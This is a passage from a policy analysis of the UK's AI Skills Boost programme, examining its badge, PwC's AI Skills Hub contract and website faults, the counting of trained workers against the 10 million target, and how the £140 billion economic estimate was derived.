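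The objection applies much more to the way learners have to find the foundation courses than to the courses themselves, which are free. Confident users can ignore the paid listings and look for the blue mark, but people with few digital skills may not know what the mark means. When a government site suggests a £590 course, they may assume that the useful training costs money.

Pember also said it was unclear how the courses related to national digital skills standards. The UK's existing Essential Digital Skills Framework describes what adults need to be able to do with technology in life and at work, starting with basics such as turning on a device and using a mouse. *The AI-embedded Essential Digital Skills Framework*, which the employers' coalition FutureDotNow produced with DSIT, adds AI to a list of 25 tasks for workers. One task is taking care over what they share online, because it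 leaves a permanent record and companies may use it to train AI.

That task overlaps with the benchmark's skills on risks and privacy settings. But the benchmark does not refer to the framework, so a college tutor cannot use the benchmark to work out which digital skills a learner needs before starting an AI course, or what the learner should study next. DSIT was involved in both the framework and AI Skills Boost, so it was well placed to connect them.

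Skills England found that many employers do not know which AI skills their staff need, and Smith's case for short courses begins with this problem. A list of six skills gives these employers a starting point. Workers can fit a short course around a job and get some recognition for it through a badge. Smith also stressed speed, because AI is changing quickly and businesses need the skills now.

For many workers, the realistic alternative to a short course is no course. In *AI skills at work*, a post on the Skills England blog, Slater (2026) wrote that staff in many organisations learn to use AI informally, through trial and error. They might not discover that chatbots invent facts until they have sent a customer the wrong information. A 20-minute course could usefully warn them about such errors, even if it is too short to teach good judgement.

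Smith defended the selected courses, while Pember mostly criticised the catalogue around them. Content Design London proposed replacing the site with one page of links to the 14 courses, which would address much of Pember's criticism. Beginners would then see no fees, but the connection to digital skills standards would still need separate work.

### What an employer can learn from the badge

Skills England intends the badge to show employers that a worker can use simple AI tools safely, effectively and responsibly. The OECD entry on the Hub describes the badge as "assurance for employers".

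The badge reliably shows only that the holder has completed a course that someone judged to cover the six skills. An employer cannot tell from the badge alone whether the holder spent 20 minutes or nine hours on the course, or had to answer any questions. IBM's badge gives firmer evidence, because anyone can look up the required score. The government could bring its badge closer to its own description by adding a short common test, such as finding the errors in a chatbot's summary. A test would make the badge slower to earn and would probably put some people off.

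Learning News, a trade publication about workplace training, described the benchmark as one of the first attempts to define a new skill nationally while employees were still working it out for themselves. Providing that definition may be the benchmark's main use. A manager at a small firm can use the six skills as a checklist for training staff, whether or not anyone earns a badge.

There is little evidence so far that employers use the badge to choose staff. The companies and business groups that supplied statements for the January launch, including Barclays and BT, wrote about training, confidence and productivity, but none promised to ask for the badge when recruiting. Barclays and BT are large enough employers that listing the badge in their job advertisements could have given it some value.

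DSIT's January explainer does not give the number of badges, and the department withheld figures for individual courses as commercially sensitive. Employers therefore cannot tell how common the badge is, or whether most holders took one of the shortest courses. The partners' working groups on badges and evaluation could recommend publishing the number of badges and the share of holders who took one of the shortest courses, without revealing any one company's total.

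## Building the website: contract, cost and faults

PwC won the contract for the AI Skills Hub 13 months before Kendall opened the site to every adult. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), acting through Innovate UK, had ordered a service for businesses in four industries, so many critics in January 2026 judged the Hub against a purpose it did not have when UKRI bought it. But some of the faults they found, such as poor accessibility and wrong legal advice, would have mattered on a site of any size.

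### The contract

UKRI (2024) invited bids in July 2024, with a ceiling of £4,166,667 before VAT, or £5 million including VAT. The competition was open to any company, and 11 bid. PwC won with a price of £4,148,645, according to award notice 001337-2025 (UKRI, 2025) on Find a Tender, the government's website for public contracts.

PwC's price was only £18,022 (0.4%) below the ceiling. Quality counted for 85% of the score and price for 15%, so a bidder who knew the ceiling had more to gain from promising extra work than from cutting the price.

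The contract ran from 16 December 2024 to 31 March 2026, about two and a half months less than the 18 months UKRI had advertised. UKRI could extend it by up to a year for another £822,522. The site stayed online after March, so UKRI probably used at least part of this option.

UKRI classed the purchase as business and management consultancy. The specification, which UKRI (2025) published with the contract, describes a hub that would eventually fund itself. PwC had to identify a source of income that could keep the Hub running until March 2034. UKRI would not pay for capital infrastructure or course writing.

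In a blog post published on launch day, *The UK paid £4.1 million for a bookmarks site*, the programmer Mahad Kalam complained that the government had left out small British web companies. They were allowed to bid, and UKRI described the contract as suitable for them. But the winner also had to hold events across the UK and work with thousands of organisations, which a small web company would have struggled to do without partners.

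### What the money covered

Most reports put the cost at £4.1 million. In April 2026 Lloyd told the Lords that the contract had received £4 million, which is consistent with the same sum rounded down. UKRI published the total, to the pound, in January 2025, although Carmi and colleagues later wrote that nobody knew the precise amount because the government had not been transparent. But UKRI blacked out the schedule of charges as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money paid for the website.

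Lloyd named four broad uses of the money. The table sets them beside the work in UKRI's specification and the results known so far.

| Use of the money | What UKRI ordered | Known results |
|---|---|---|
| Building and maintaining the site | A course catalogue, a tool for assessing a firm's training needs, a map of AI talent and a regularly updated guide to AI technologies | More than 660 courses listed by January 2026 |
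| Research | Regular reports on skills shortages and gaps in training, drawing on at least 500 organisations | A survey of employers in the four industries |
| Outreach | Webinars, workshops, marketing and, if possible, roadshows | More than 65 events by January 2026 |
| Business support | Help with training for 500 organisations in the first six months, rising to 2,000 over the next 12 | More than 2,000 employers and learners consulted |

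It is hard to judge whether PwC met its targets, as the last row shows. UKRI's target was for organisations that received help with training, but PwC's published figure combines employers with individual learners and covers consultation, so PwC could have reached the target or fallen far short of it.

### Testing the claim about a list of links

For £4.1 million, UKRI bought hundreds of listings as well as events, research and business support. The best-known criticism, that the UK paid this much for a list of links, is therefore wrong about what UKRI bought. Content Design London's *The public deserves services that are useful, usable and safe* makes the criticism most sharply, putting the public's return at 14 links to courses that already existed. A beginner looking for the free foundation courses does get little more than that.

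However, a wide scope does not make the price reasonable. It can be roughly checked against the government's prices for similar work. The optional extension would have paid for another year of the Hub at about £69,000 a month, compared with an average of £268,000 a month under the main contract. In August 2026 the government sought a supplier for a replacement site, with a budget of up to £1.5 million before VAT for about 30 months, or at most about £50,000 a month. According to DSIT's *Invitation to Tender* (2026), that budget has to cover design, building, hosting, course checks and digital badges.

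If PwC's website cost as much as the whole replacement budget, around £2.6 million of the original contract paid for other work. The actual split could be quite different, since the new supplier will start with an existing catalogue and two sites to learn from. The Skills Toolkit of 2020, which also directed people to other providers' courses, suggests a similar price for a site of this kind. Patel reported that the Department for Education spent more than £1 million on it.

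The critics' estimates are much lower. Kalam thought a small company could have built a better site for less than 5% of the cost, or about £207,000. Content Design London said a site that did so little should have cost thousands and needed only a content designer and a morning's work. Neither estimate includes the research or events, and Content Design London, which sells training in web writing, has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, the gap between £207,000 and £4.1 million is so large that UKRI could best answer its critics by publishing the cost of the website alone.

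### The cost per registered learner

The Hub had 55,952 registered learners on 19 March 2026, a cost of about £71 each on Lloyd's figure of £4 million, or £74 on the full contract price. In late January, when the site had just over 2,000 users, the same calculation would have given almost £2,000 each. The cost per learner fell because publicity around the launch brought in more users, while the contract price stayed the same.

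The measure is also poor because it leaves out most of the training, which takes place elsewhere, and includes visitors who create an account but never open a course. Dividing the £4 million by the programme's roughly one million completions gives about £4 per course, but those completions include training in which the Hub played no part.

UKRI's specification contained better measures. PwC had to survey users 6 to 12 months after they began using the Hub, asking which courses they had taken because of it, whether they were using the new skills and whether they had trained anyone else. It also had to count how many reported changes in how they worked. UKRI could use these answers to calculate the cost per person who learned something useful through the Hub. Lloyd promised a similar assessment of value for money, including time saved and any increase in the use of AI within organisations.

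### Accessibility and navigation

Kalam reported on launch day that PwC acknowledged the site did not fully meet accessibility standards. These standards are meant to make websites usable by people with disabilities, including those who cannot see the screen or use a mouse. Kalam added that the shortcomings made the site confusing for everyone else too.

Content Design London found more problems by inviting web professionals to review the site together on LinkedIn. Laura Baines, a web editor at the University of Manchester, noticed that the AI Skills Boost page had centred text, which is hard to read, and no proper heading structure. Its top heading was coded as a fourth-level heading. Blind people often use screen readers, which read a page aloud, and jump between headings to find what they need. Headings in the wrong order make that harder.

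Content Design London then sent UKRI a freedom of information request. UKRI replied that PwC had run workshops, focus groups and user testing, and that a white paper would set out what users needed. Content Design London describes the answers in *What 6 FOI requests reveal about government campaign websites*. They contained no evidence that disabled people had taken part in the testing. The white paper was still unpublished in summer 2026, months after the contract's original end date.

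The names also confused two reviewers. Lauren Stranks, who designs websites at the BBC, could not tell whether the site was called Skills Boost or Skills Hub, because its address did not match the title on the home page. Rachel Johnston, who works on product design at Protas, did not know what either one was or how to choose between them. A search for the Hub brought up several competing government pages. Other reviewers could not tell whether the site was for everyone or only for workers, or which logos and coloured boxes were links.

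These were the opinions of volunteers who came looking for faults, and some complaints were matters of taste, such as the music in a video. A test with ordinary learners would have been stronger evidence, but if the names confused two professionals, people with less experience of websites are unlikely to have found them easier.

One apparent design mistake began in the contract. Nicola O'Connor of the company William Joseph noticed that the registration questions covered only agriculture, construction, transport and the creative industries, on a site meant for everyone. UKRI's specification required PwC to ask new users about the same four industries, plus software and AI development. The questions made sense for the original service, but it seems nobody revised them when the government widened the audience.

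Kalam described two faults with the site. The button for enrolling on a course was tiny, and a visitor who missed it and scrolled down found only a comment section. The site runs on Invision Community, ready-made software for online forums, which probably explains the comments. The more serious fault was that a link at the top of the site to a "Skills & Training Gap Analysis" led to a page closed to the public, because UKRI had asked for a tool for businesses to assess their training needs. The page may have been open to some users with accounts, but a small employer visiting for the first time could not have known that.

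Kalam also called the site "vibecoded", meaning built by describing it to an AI tool, and Content Design London believed that AI had written the text. Neither offered proof. The site uses Invision's software, so AI is unlikely to have generated all of it, though it could have produced the wording or some of the pages.

### Old and missing courses

UKRI asked PwC to select and organise existing material, and expressly excluded course writing. Kalam criticised PwC for linking to other companies' courses instead of writing its own. One example was a free course on Trailhead, Salesforce's training site, which Kalam was fairly certain was older than the contract. Using existing courses was sensible for a service meant to help employers who could not find suitable training, and it avoided paying twice for the same lessons.

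PwC's catalogue depended on careful selection, which seems to have had serious gaps. According to the blog evinfo.info, The Telegraph found courses that did not exist, that nobody could complete, that were more than 20 years old or that required people to attend workshops in rural Canada. The blog is hostile to the Hub and names none of the faulty listings, so its summary is weak evidence of how common they were. But even a few suggest that nobody had checked every entry before the launch. A dead link on an official site is worse for a beginner than no link, because it wastes time and may put them off trying another course.

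### The copyright course

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for the rights of people whose work AI companies use, found the most embarrassing error on launch day. A one-hour course on AI and intellectual property taught learners about "fair use", a doctrine of US copyright law. It explained the four factors American courts consider and said that AI-generated material might qualify, without making clear that the doctrine did not apply in Britain.

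US courts can excuse many kinds of unlicensed copying as fair use after weighing the purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. UK law has the narrower "fair dealing", which protects copying only for purposes listed in statute, such as criticism, news reporting and non-commercial research.

The mistake could have cost a learner money. Suppose a café owner who has taken the course uses an AI image in an advertisement, and the image closely copies a photographer's work. The owner might expect to defend it by arguing that it did not harm the photographer's sales. In the UK that argument would probably fail before harm was even considered, because ordinary advertising is not one of the listed purposes.

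The journalist Graham Lovelace asked DSIT about the course that afternoon, he writes in *UK government is embroiled in controversy over flagship AI training hub*. The course disappeared from the Hub shortly afterwards. DSIT said it had removed the course temporarily for a review and that it took the accuracy of everything on the site seriously. It did not say when the review would end.

Lovelace also contacted VinciWorks, the London company that made the course. Its marketing chief, Shmuli Goldberg, said VinciWorks had no agreement with the Hub and had not known the site was using its material. The company had written the course for a global audience. It has since changed the wording to make clear that fair use is an American doctrine.

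Goldberg said the Hub had used the material "without permission", and Lovelace concluded that this infringed the company's rights. Whether it did depends on whether the Hub linked to the course or copied it. UK law does not usually require permission for a simple link to a page that anyone can already read for free, but copying the course onto the Hub would normally need a licence. Either way, an email to VinciWorks before the launch would probably have revealed that the course was not meant for UK learners.

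### Who holds learners' data

UKRI is the controller of learners' personal data, which means it decides why and how the Hub uses that data. PwC is the processor and may handle the data only on UKRI's instructions. Invision hosts the data within the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), as Lloyd told the Lords in February 2026.

The specification lists what PwC had to collect from each new user, as a minimum:

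- name and email address
- job title
- employer's name, postcode and size
- industry
- how far the employer had got in using AI

UKRI also asked for equality data, which can include sensitive details such as ethnicity or disability. PwC was to report on training uptake without identifying individuals.

Under the contract, PwC needs UKRI's written consent before it sends personal data outside the UK or lets another company process it. PwC must also report any breach to UKRI immediately and allow audits. UKRI blacked out most of the schedule that describes the processing, so learners can see the general safeguards but not the full instructions.

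Lloyd said that the Hub shares data only where the law permits, with service providers such as Invision or with others when the law requires it. She did not mention course providers or explain what information passes between them and the programme when someone earns a badge. Nothing in her answer suggests that Google or Microsoft receives a learner's Hub profile, but "such as" means the Hub may share data with companies she did not name.

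Learners may give the providers more personal data than the Hub does. The letting agency's administrator, for example, leaves the Hub to take her course. If the provider asks her to open an account, she gives it her details directly, and the provider's own privacy policy applies. The Hub could display a notice about this as she leaves.

### Replies and a replacement

The government has defended the cost by pointing to everything the contract covered, and it responded to the copyright complaint by removing the course. PwC has said much less in public. In its launch announcement, PwC UK promised "practical, job-ready skills". The contract may partly explain why PwC has said so little, since the company needs UKRI's written consent to publicise the contract or make press announcements about it.

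The government's most substantial response to the other faults is its plan to replace the site. DSIT began consulting possible suppliers in June 2026. The tender was published in August under DSIT's name, although Burnham had abolished the department three weeks earlier. The tender is for one website combining "the existing AI Skills Boost and AI Skills Hub services", so the confusion over names had lasted at least six months after the launch.

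The new supplier will have to meet accessibility requirements, provide tools for learners to assess their own skills, check courses and their providers, and keep the catalogue up to date. These duties closely match the main complaints, although the government did not present the tender as an admission that the first site had failed. The government planned to run the contract from October 2026 to March 2029, with an option to end it every 12 months.

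## Counting how many people have been trained

The target for AI Skills Boost is a number of people, but the government publishes its total in course completions. The programme's partners had reported more than 1.7 million completions by June 2026. The number of people who took those courses could be anything up to that total, and ministers have given neither a figure nor an estimate.

### Completions, accounts and people

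Official statements about the programme's progress use two units, and the target uses a third.

| Unit | What it counts | Latest figure found | Weakness as a measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course completion | One finished course, as reported by a partner | More than 1.7 million (June 2026) | One person can account for several |
| Registered learner | One person with an account on the AI Skills Hub | 65,965 (24 April 2026) | Includes people who never finish a course, and leaves out training on other platforms |
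| Person trained | One worker who has gained AI skills | None | The government has not defined it |

The target is to "upskill" 10 million UK workers. DSIT did not say in its January explainer how much a worker has to learn to count as upskilled, and no later document seems to specify this.

The government could use the AI foundations badge to define a trained worker as anyone who has completed a course covering all six benchmark skills. The running total is much broader because it includes every AI course from every founding partner. An experienced data scientist who finishes an advanced machine learning course adds one to the total, as does someone who finishes a short introduction to a single product, but neither would count as trained under the badge definition. The choice of definition could change the result by millions, and the government can still choose after the results are in.

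A smaller problem is that the target is for workers, but every adult can take the courses, including students and retired people. A retired person who finishes a course adds to the number of completions but not to the number of trained workers.

### What the first million includes

The 11 founding companies calculated the January 2026 total of 1,001,147 course completions themselves. The UK government called their calculations "self-reported" in a note at the end of its press release. It described no outside check and published no common rule for when a course counts as finished, so each company may have counted completions differently.

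The companies counted training for their own employees and customers, as well as courses delivered in 2025 through One Big Thing, the civil service's annual training drive. Those courses could make up a large share of the total. The civil service employs roughly half a million people, so if a fifth of them each finished one course from a partner company, they would supply about a tenth of the first million. DSIT withheld the actual number, and every other breakdown, as commercially sensitive.

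Counting employees and civil servants is reasonable, because they are UK workers and the target doesn't exclude them. But many would probably have had the training anyway. Barclays, for example, has given AI tools to 100,000 people worldwide, so it has its own reasons to teach staff to use them. The total therefore doesn't measure how much extra training the programme has caused. Without a breakdown, we also can't tell whether the first million courses went mainly to beginners in small firms or to staff at large technology companies.

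Ministers have sometimes described the total more favourably than DSIT did. In April Narayan told the Commons that the programme had delivered more than 1 million "free AI training courses to workers across the UK". DSIT described the total as including customers and platform users, who may not be in work, and did not say that every course was free.

The companies' own publicity adds to the confusion. In the January press release, Microsoft's UK chief executive, Darren Hardman, said the company had already trained more than 1.5 million people in AI in the UK, 50% more than the completions reported by all 11 founders together. Microsoft probably included training from before June 2025, and it may define training more loosely. Accenture similarly claims to have reached more than one million people, but its scheme also helps people get online. Adding such figures to the programme's total would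 count some people twice.

### From 1 million to 1.7 million

The next total came on 8 June 2026, when ministers held a summit on AI adoption. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* reported over 1.7 million courses completed through the programme. It gave no breakdown and did not specify how many partners had supplied data. Thirteen organisations had joined since the first count, so some of the increase may have come from adding their courses.

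Measured between the two announcements, completions rose by about 160,000 a month, compared with about 130,000 a month before January.

The government does not appear to have published a later total by early December 2026, although the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade cited the programme on 1 December. If training continued at the first year's average rate, the total would have reached about 2.5 million by then.

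Members of both Houses tried in the spring to find out how many people had taken courses. In March a peer asked how many users had registered and completed a course through the site. Lloyd gave the number of registered learners and the total for courses. On 21 April an MP asked for separate figures for individuals and courses. Narayan replied eight days later that there had not been time to answer before Prorogation, the formal end of the parliamentary session.

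A third question, in May, also asked how DSIT tracked individuals. In his answer of 5 June, Narayan again gave the number of registered learners and the January course total, but he did not describe a tracking method. He promised a progress update "shortly", which came three days later and was another count of courses. After three questions, the simpler explanation is that DSIT had no estimate of the number of people trained, although it may have had one that it preferred not to release.

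### Registered learners on the Hub

The Hub's own figures are smaller but easier to interpret. PwC UK reported just over 2,000 users on 28 January. The Hub had 55,952 registered learners on 19 March and 65,965 on 24 April.

Most of that growth followed the launch publicity. The site gained nearly 1,100 learners a day in the 50 days to 19 March, and about 280 a day in the next five weeks. If the slower rate continued, the Hub would have around 540,000 registered learners at the end of 2030, or about 5% of the target. New advertising or the planned replacement site could change that rate, but the Hub would need to grow far faster to become the main route to 10 million.

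So far it is a minor route. If every learner registered by 24 April had finished exactly one course, they would account for less than 4% of the 1.7 million completions. Some will have finished several courses and others none, and neither Lloyd nor Narayan said how many learners had completed a course.

### The pace needed to reach 10 million

Whether the programme is on schedule depends mainly on how many courses each person takes. The end of 2030 is almost 55 months after the announcement of 8 June 2026. The programme took 12 months to reach 1.7 million course completions, or about 142,000 a month.

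If every completion belongs to a different worker, the programme has trained 1.7 million people and has 8.3 million to go. It would need to train about 151,000 people a month over the remaining 55 months, only 7% more than the average so far. The rate since January has been higher than the required rate.

If each person completes two courses, the 1.7 million completions represent 850,000 people, and training 10 million people would take 20 million completions. The partners would still have to deliver 18.3 million, or about 333,000 a month, which is 2.3 times the average so far.

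The average number of courses per person in the UK is unknown, but Singapore has published figures for its own AI training. *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026), a parliamentary reply from Singapore's Ministry of Education, reports that just over 105,000 people had taken up 137,000 places on AI courses supported by SkillsFuture, the national training scheme. That is about 1.3 places per person. The table applies this ratio to the UK, treating each place as a completed course.

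| Courses per person | People trained by June 2026 | Completions needed for 10 million people | Completions needed each month | Compared with the average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 million | 10 million | 151,000 | 7% faster |
| 1.3 | 1.3 million | 13 million | 205,000 | 45% faster |
| 2 | 850,000 | 20 million | 333,000 | 2.3 times as fast |

The British ratio could easily be higher than Singapore's, because some of the UK courses last only 20 minutes and people can finish several in an afternoon. The ratio will probably also rise over time, because AI tools change and workers who took a course in 2025 may need another by 2028. At the average pace so far, the partners would report about 9.5 million completions by the end of 2030. That would be close to the target of 10 million workers if a different person completed each course, but less than half the target if people took two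 courses each.

These calculations assume that "by 2030" means by the end of that year. If the government meant the start of 2030, the partners have about 43 months, and even the easiest case requires 193,000 completions a month. The calculations also assume that every learner is a worker and that any AI course counts as training. Under the badge definition, more people would still need training, but nobody outside the programme can say how many more.

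### How the Skills Toolkit figures fell apart

The government had the same problem with the Skills Toolkit, which the Department for Education launched in April 2020. Its figures also depended on outside providers. Ministers praised its take-up, and the newspaper *FE Week* spent the next two years finding out what the figures represented.

The department first claimed that 136,000 people had started courses in the opening month, then withdrew the figure because of overcounting. That autumn the skills minister, Gillian Keegan, told the shadow chancellor, Anneliese Dodds, that there had been 97,615 course starts by 30 September. Two weeks later Keegan put the total at 118,011 by 4 October. The difference implied more than 20,000 new starts in four days, about eight times the usual daily rate. Camden reported in *‘Deeply concerning’: Minister’s ‘Skills Toolkit’ figures prove inaccurate, DfE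 admits* that the department could not confirm the increase.

The cause was that learners could use 39 of the 79 courses without registering, so some providers counted visits to a web address and reported them as starts. Camden reported in *Registrations for DfE’s £1m ‘skills toolkit’* that the department also did not know which country the visitors were in. One finance course from the training company Corndel had 8,090 starts in the official figures, though Corndel said at the time that it did not track use of the material and had sent the department no registration data.

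Completions were no more consistent. In *Revealed*, Camden set out the rules that different providers used in early 2021:

- Corndel recorded a completion when a user had spent at least three minutes on one part of its course.
- The Good Things Foundation, a digital inclusion charity, recorded one when a learner reached the end of a resource and clicked a button to move on.
- Learning Curve Group required learners to submit assessments and score 75%.
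- FutureLearn required them to mark more than 90% of the steps as done, attempt every test question and score over 70%.

A three-minute visit and a passed test each counted as one in the national total, which had reached 30,254 completions from 162,320 registrations by 24 January 2021.

When asked how many people had started and completed Toolkit courses, Keegan also counted courses rather than people, giving 138,000 registrations and 25,000 completions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Skills Toolkit* (2021). Five years later, Lloyd and Narayan also gave course figures when asked about people.

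In March 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which checks whether official figures meet a code of practice, wrote to the department's chief statistician. In the letter, *Use of unpublished data during Parliamentary Questions*, deputy director Gregory (2021) welcomed the decision to include the Toolkit in an official release but objected to ministers using figures that the public could not yet see. Gregory added that readers might struggle to find the data in the release and that the notes left out some limitations, such as which countries the figures covered.

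Within weeks, the department added warnings, including that a completion "may simply represent that a user has accessed learning material", as Camden reported in *DfE admits official Skills Toolkit completion data may just be starts*. The department stopped publishing the figures after May 2022 because some providers were not sending complete data. The last totals were about 256,200 registrations and 51,700 completions, according to Camden's *Skills toolkit platform launched in lockdown is under review*. The platform later closed.

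AI Skills Boost shares some of the Toolkit's weaknesses, because providers again count their own learners and the government adds the results together without publishing a shared definition. Patel linked the two schemes in launch week, quoting a warning from Sue Pember, a former senior skills official in government, that "take-up and outcomes matter more than headline registration numbers". Pember had criticised the Toolkit's figures for the same reason in 2020.

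The comparison is unfair to AI Skills Boost in one respect, because its main total counts completions, while ministers promoted the Toolkit mostly with registrations. AI Skills Boost also reached about 19 times the Toolkit's total in less than eight months, which suggests that much of its total comes from company training systems rather than visitors to a public website. An employer's system usually records which employee took a course, which is better evidence than a web hit.

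Officials were more open about the Toolkit, however. They eventually published registrations and completions for individual courses, including a popular one from Cisco, which is now a partner in AI Skills Boost. This weakens the claim that commercial sensitivity rules out publishing any breakdown today.

### The Open University comparison

The UK government called AI Skills Boost "the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson started the Open University". It supports the claim only by comparing about 2 million degree holders with a target of 10 million workers.

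The first number has already been reached, while the second is planned. By June 2026 the programme had trained at most 1.7 million people, or 850,000 if each had taken two courses, so the Open University was still ahead on the government's own measure. The university's total also leaves out everyone who studied there without taking a degree, whereas the AI total includes anyone who finished a short introductory course.

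The gap in the amount of teaching is much wider. An honours degree in England normally takes about 3,600 hours of study, so 2 million degrees come to 7.2 billion hours. If 10 million workers each took the longest foundation course, at nine hours, they would study for 90 million hours, one eightieth of that total. To match the university, each worker would need 720 hours of training. Some of the partners' advanced courses are much longer than nine hours, but there is no sign that they are typical.

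To show that AI Skills Boost is the biggest programme since the Open University, the government would also have to compare it with every programme in between, such as apprenticeships or the individual learning accounts of the early 2000s. Its note mentions none of these. AI Skills Boost may well have the largest headcount target of any British training scheme in that period, but a target is only the number of people the government aims to train.

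Two months before the launch, a peer had made a more modest comparison in the House of Lords. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Workforce Training*, the peer accepted that many AI courses already existed and offered the Open University, Wilson's 1969 initiative, as a template for getting more of the population to take them. The Open University is a sensible model for reaching people who would not otherwise study, regardless of which scheme is bigger.

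### What a sound count would need

The government would first have to define a trained worker. It could count people who earn the badge, complete a partner course above a certain length, or pass a short test. Each choice has drawbacks, but a published definition would keep the target's meaning from changing as 2030 approaches. Partners would also need a common rule for when a course counts as finished, since the Toolkit's totals became meaningless without one.

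Next, each partner could report how many different people it had trained as well as how many courses they had completed. Most companies could do this from their own user accounts. The sum of these figures would be an upper limit on the total, because some people will have trained with two or more partners, and the largest single figure would be a lower limit. For example, if Microsoft reported the most learners, with 400,000, and the other partners reported 600,000 between them, the true number would be between 400,000 and 1 million. A survey asking learners which partners they had used could narrow the range without the companies exchanging anyone's personal data.

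The count would also need to sort learners into a few basic categories, mainly whether they are in work, employed by a partner or working for an SME. The January and June announcements gave no figure for SMEs, which have their own target of at least 2 million. Officials could combine the companies' data before publishing these categories, which would address most of the concern about commercial secrets.

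England already has a suitable model in the Department for Education's *Further education and skills*, which counts adult learners and reports falls as well as rises. It recorded 365,530 adults in essential skills courses between August 2025 and April 2026, down 14.8% on the year before. These are accredited official statistics, which means the regulator has independently reviewed them. Participation and completion data for government-funded apprenticeships and Skills Bootcamps that teach AI appear on the same public service, as Narayan pointed out in April. AI Skills Boost could publish its figures there too, even though companies pay for its courses.

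Some of this would take months to arrange, but the programme issues the badges itself, so officials could count badge holders now without asking any company for permission.

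## Where the £140 billion figure comes from

The £140 billion figure is the top of a range. DSIT estimated that AI adoption across the whole economy could raise the UK's gross value added (GVA) in 2030 by between £55 billion and £140 billion. GVA is the value of what an economy produces minus the goods and services used up in producing it. DSIT's separate estimate for the free training is just over £7.5 billion a year.

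The UK government's January press release correctly linked "up to £140 billion in annual economic output" to wider AI adoption. But the release was about free training, and it left out both the bottom of the range and the £7.5 billion. The OECD estimated the effect on productivity growth, and DSIT converted that into pounds. The *Interim government response to the AI Champions AI adoption plans* gives the full range straight after an OECD productivity estimate, so readers may think the OECD calculated both.

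### The OECD's estimate

The £140 billion figure draws on *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, a June 2025 paper by OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and two colleagues. It estimated that over ten years AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity, or output per unit of work, in the UK and the United States. The range for Italy and Japan was 0.2 to 0.8 points. Computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 points a year to American productivity growth during the boom of the mid-1990s, so the top of the UK range would be a similar gain.

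The method multiplies three quantities. The first is how much AI improves performance on a single task. Experiments have found gains ranging from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. The economists averaged the three most precise results and got 30%.

They then estimated how much of each industry's work AI could speed up. The share is between 50% and 80% of tasks in finance, telecoms, publishing and professional services, and between about 10% and 30% in farming, mining and construction. The UK does well on this measure because the five industries with the highest shares produce around 23% of its output, compared with about 15% in Germany, Italy and Japan.

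The last quantity is adoption, the share of firms that use AI regularly in their core work. In a simplified example, if AI could speed up half the tasks in an industry and 40% of firms adopted it, the gain would be 30% × 50% × 40%, or 6%.

Nobody knows how fast AI adoption will grow, so the economists based three scenarios on earlier technologies. In the first, AI spreads as slowly as electricity did. In the second, it spreads at the pace of computers and the internet, and in the third, as fast as mobile phones. The slow scenario also limits AI to what language models could do by themselves in 2023. The other two add the effect of software built on those models.

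None of the scenarios includes a major improvement in the models after 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the estimate is probably too low in this respect. But it could also be too high, because experiments measure how quickly someone finishes a task, and a firm gains only if it puts the saved time to good use.

### DSIT's five equations

DSIT had to turn an average growth rate for 2024 to 2034 into a sum of money for one year, 2030. It published a worked example for the medium scenario:

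1. **Adoption in 2030.** Adoption starts at 5% of firms in 2024 and reaches 47% in 2034. DSIT assumed that it grows by the same factor every year, which works out at about 25%. After six years it is 5% × (47 ÷ 5)^(6/10) = 19.2%.
2. **Progress towards the 2034 level.** Adoption in 2030 is 19.2 ÷ 47 = 40.8% of its final level.
3. **The gain over the whole decade.** Productivity growth of 0.97% a year for ten years adds up to 1.0097^10 − 1 = 10.1%.
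4. **The gain by 2030.** DSIT assumed that the gain rises in step with adoption, so 40.8% of it has arrived by 2030. That is 10.1% × 40.8% = 4.1%.
5. **The gain in pounds.** Without the AI gain, DSIT expected GVA of £2,840 billion in 2030, and 4.1% of that is £117 billion.

The £2,840 billion is the UK's 2024 GVA of £2,568 billion plus the growth of about 10.6% that the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expected in March 2025. That growth is only 1.7% a year, so the figures appear to leave out inflation.

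The table applies the same steps to all three scenarios. The results match DSIT's published range.

| | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier technology used as a guide | Electricity | Computers and the internet | Mobile phones |
| AI capabilities | 2023 models | 2023 models with added software | 2023 models with added software |
| Firms using AI in 2034 | 30% | 47% | 60% |
| Extra productivity growth a year | 0.39% | 0.97% | 1.27% |
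| Total gain by 2034 | 4.0% | 10.1% | 13.5% |
| Firms using AI in 2030 | 14.7% | 19.2% | 22.2% |
| Share of 2034 adoption reached by 2030 | 48.8% | 40.8% | 37.0% |
| Gain in 2030 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Extra GVA in 2030 | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |

The second equation makes the estimate more cautious because DSIT assumed that most of the gain comes after 2030, when more firms use AI. Adding up six years of the OECD's average growth would have given £169 billion in the medium scenario and £223 billion in the rapid one. The consultancy BCG uses a similar method in *The UK’s 1 trillion AI opportunity methodology*. It calculates a gain at full adoption, multiplies it by GVA and then scales it to individual years.

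The table is also a better guide than the headline figure to what a policy to speed up adoption might achieve. The medium and rapid scenarios differ only in how quickly AI spreads, and the gap between them in 2030 is £24 billion. The slow scenario can't be compared this way because it also assumes less capable AI. Some of the £140 billion would come without government help, since firms were already adopting AI before the programme began.

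### Gains the economy already had

DSIT's formula overstates the gain for 2024, when adoption is 5%. The gain should be zero, because the OECD's growth rates apply to the decade that follows, but the fourth equation gives 10.1% × (5 ÷ 47), or about 1.1%. DSIT built its 2030 baseline on 2024 output, which already includes whatever firms gained from AI that year, so the formula counts that gain twice.

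The simplest correction is to subtract the 2024 gain from the 2030 gain. Another is to start the gain at zero and stretch the rest of the curve so that it still reaches the OECD's full total in 2034. The table shows both, recalculated from DSIT's inputs. DSIT has not published these figures.

| Extra GVA in 2030 | Slow | Medium | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's method | £55 billion | £117 billion | £141 billion |
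| After subtracting the 2024 gain | £36 billion | £87 billion | £110 billion |
| Starting at zero and reaching the full gain in 2034 | £44 billion | £97 billion | £120 billion |

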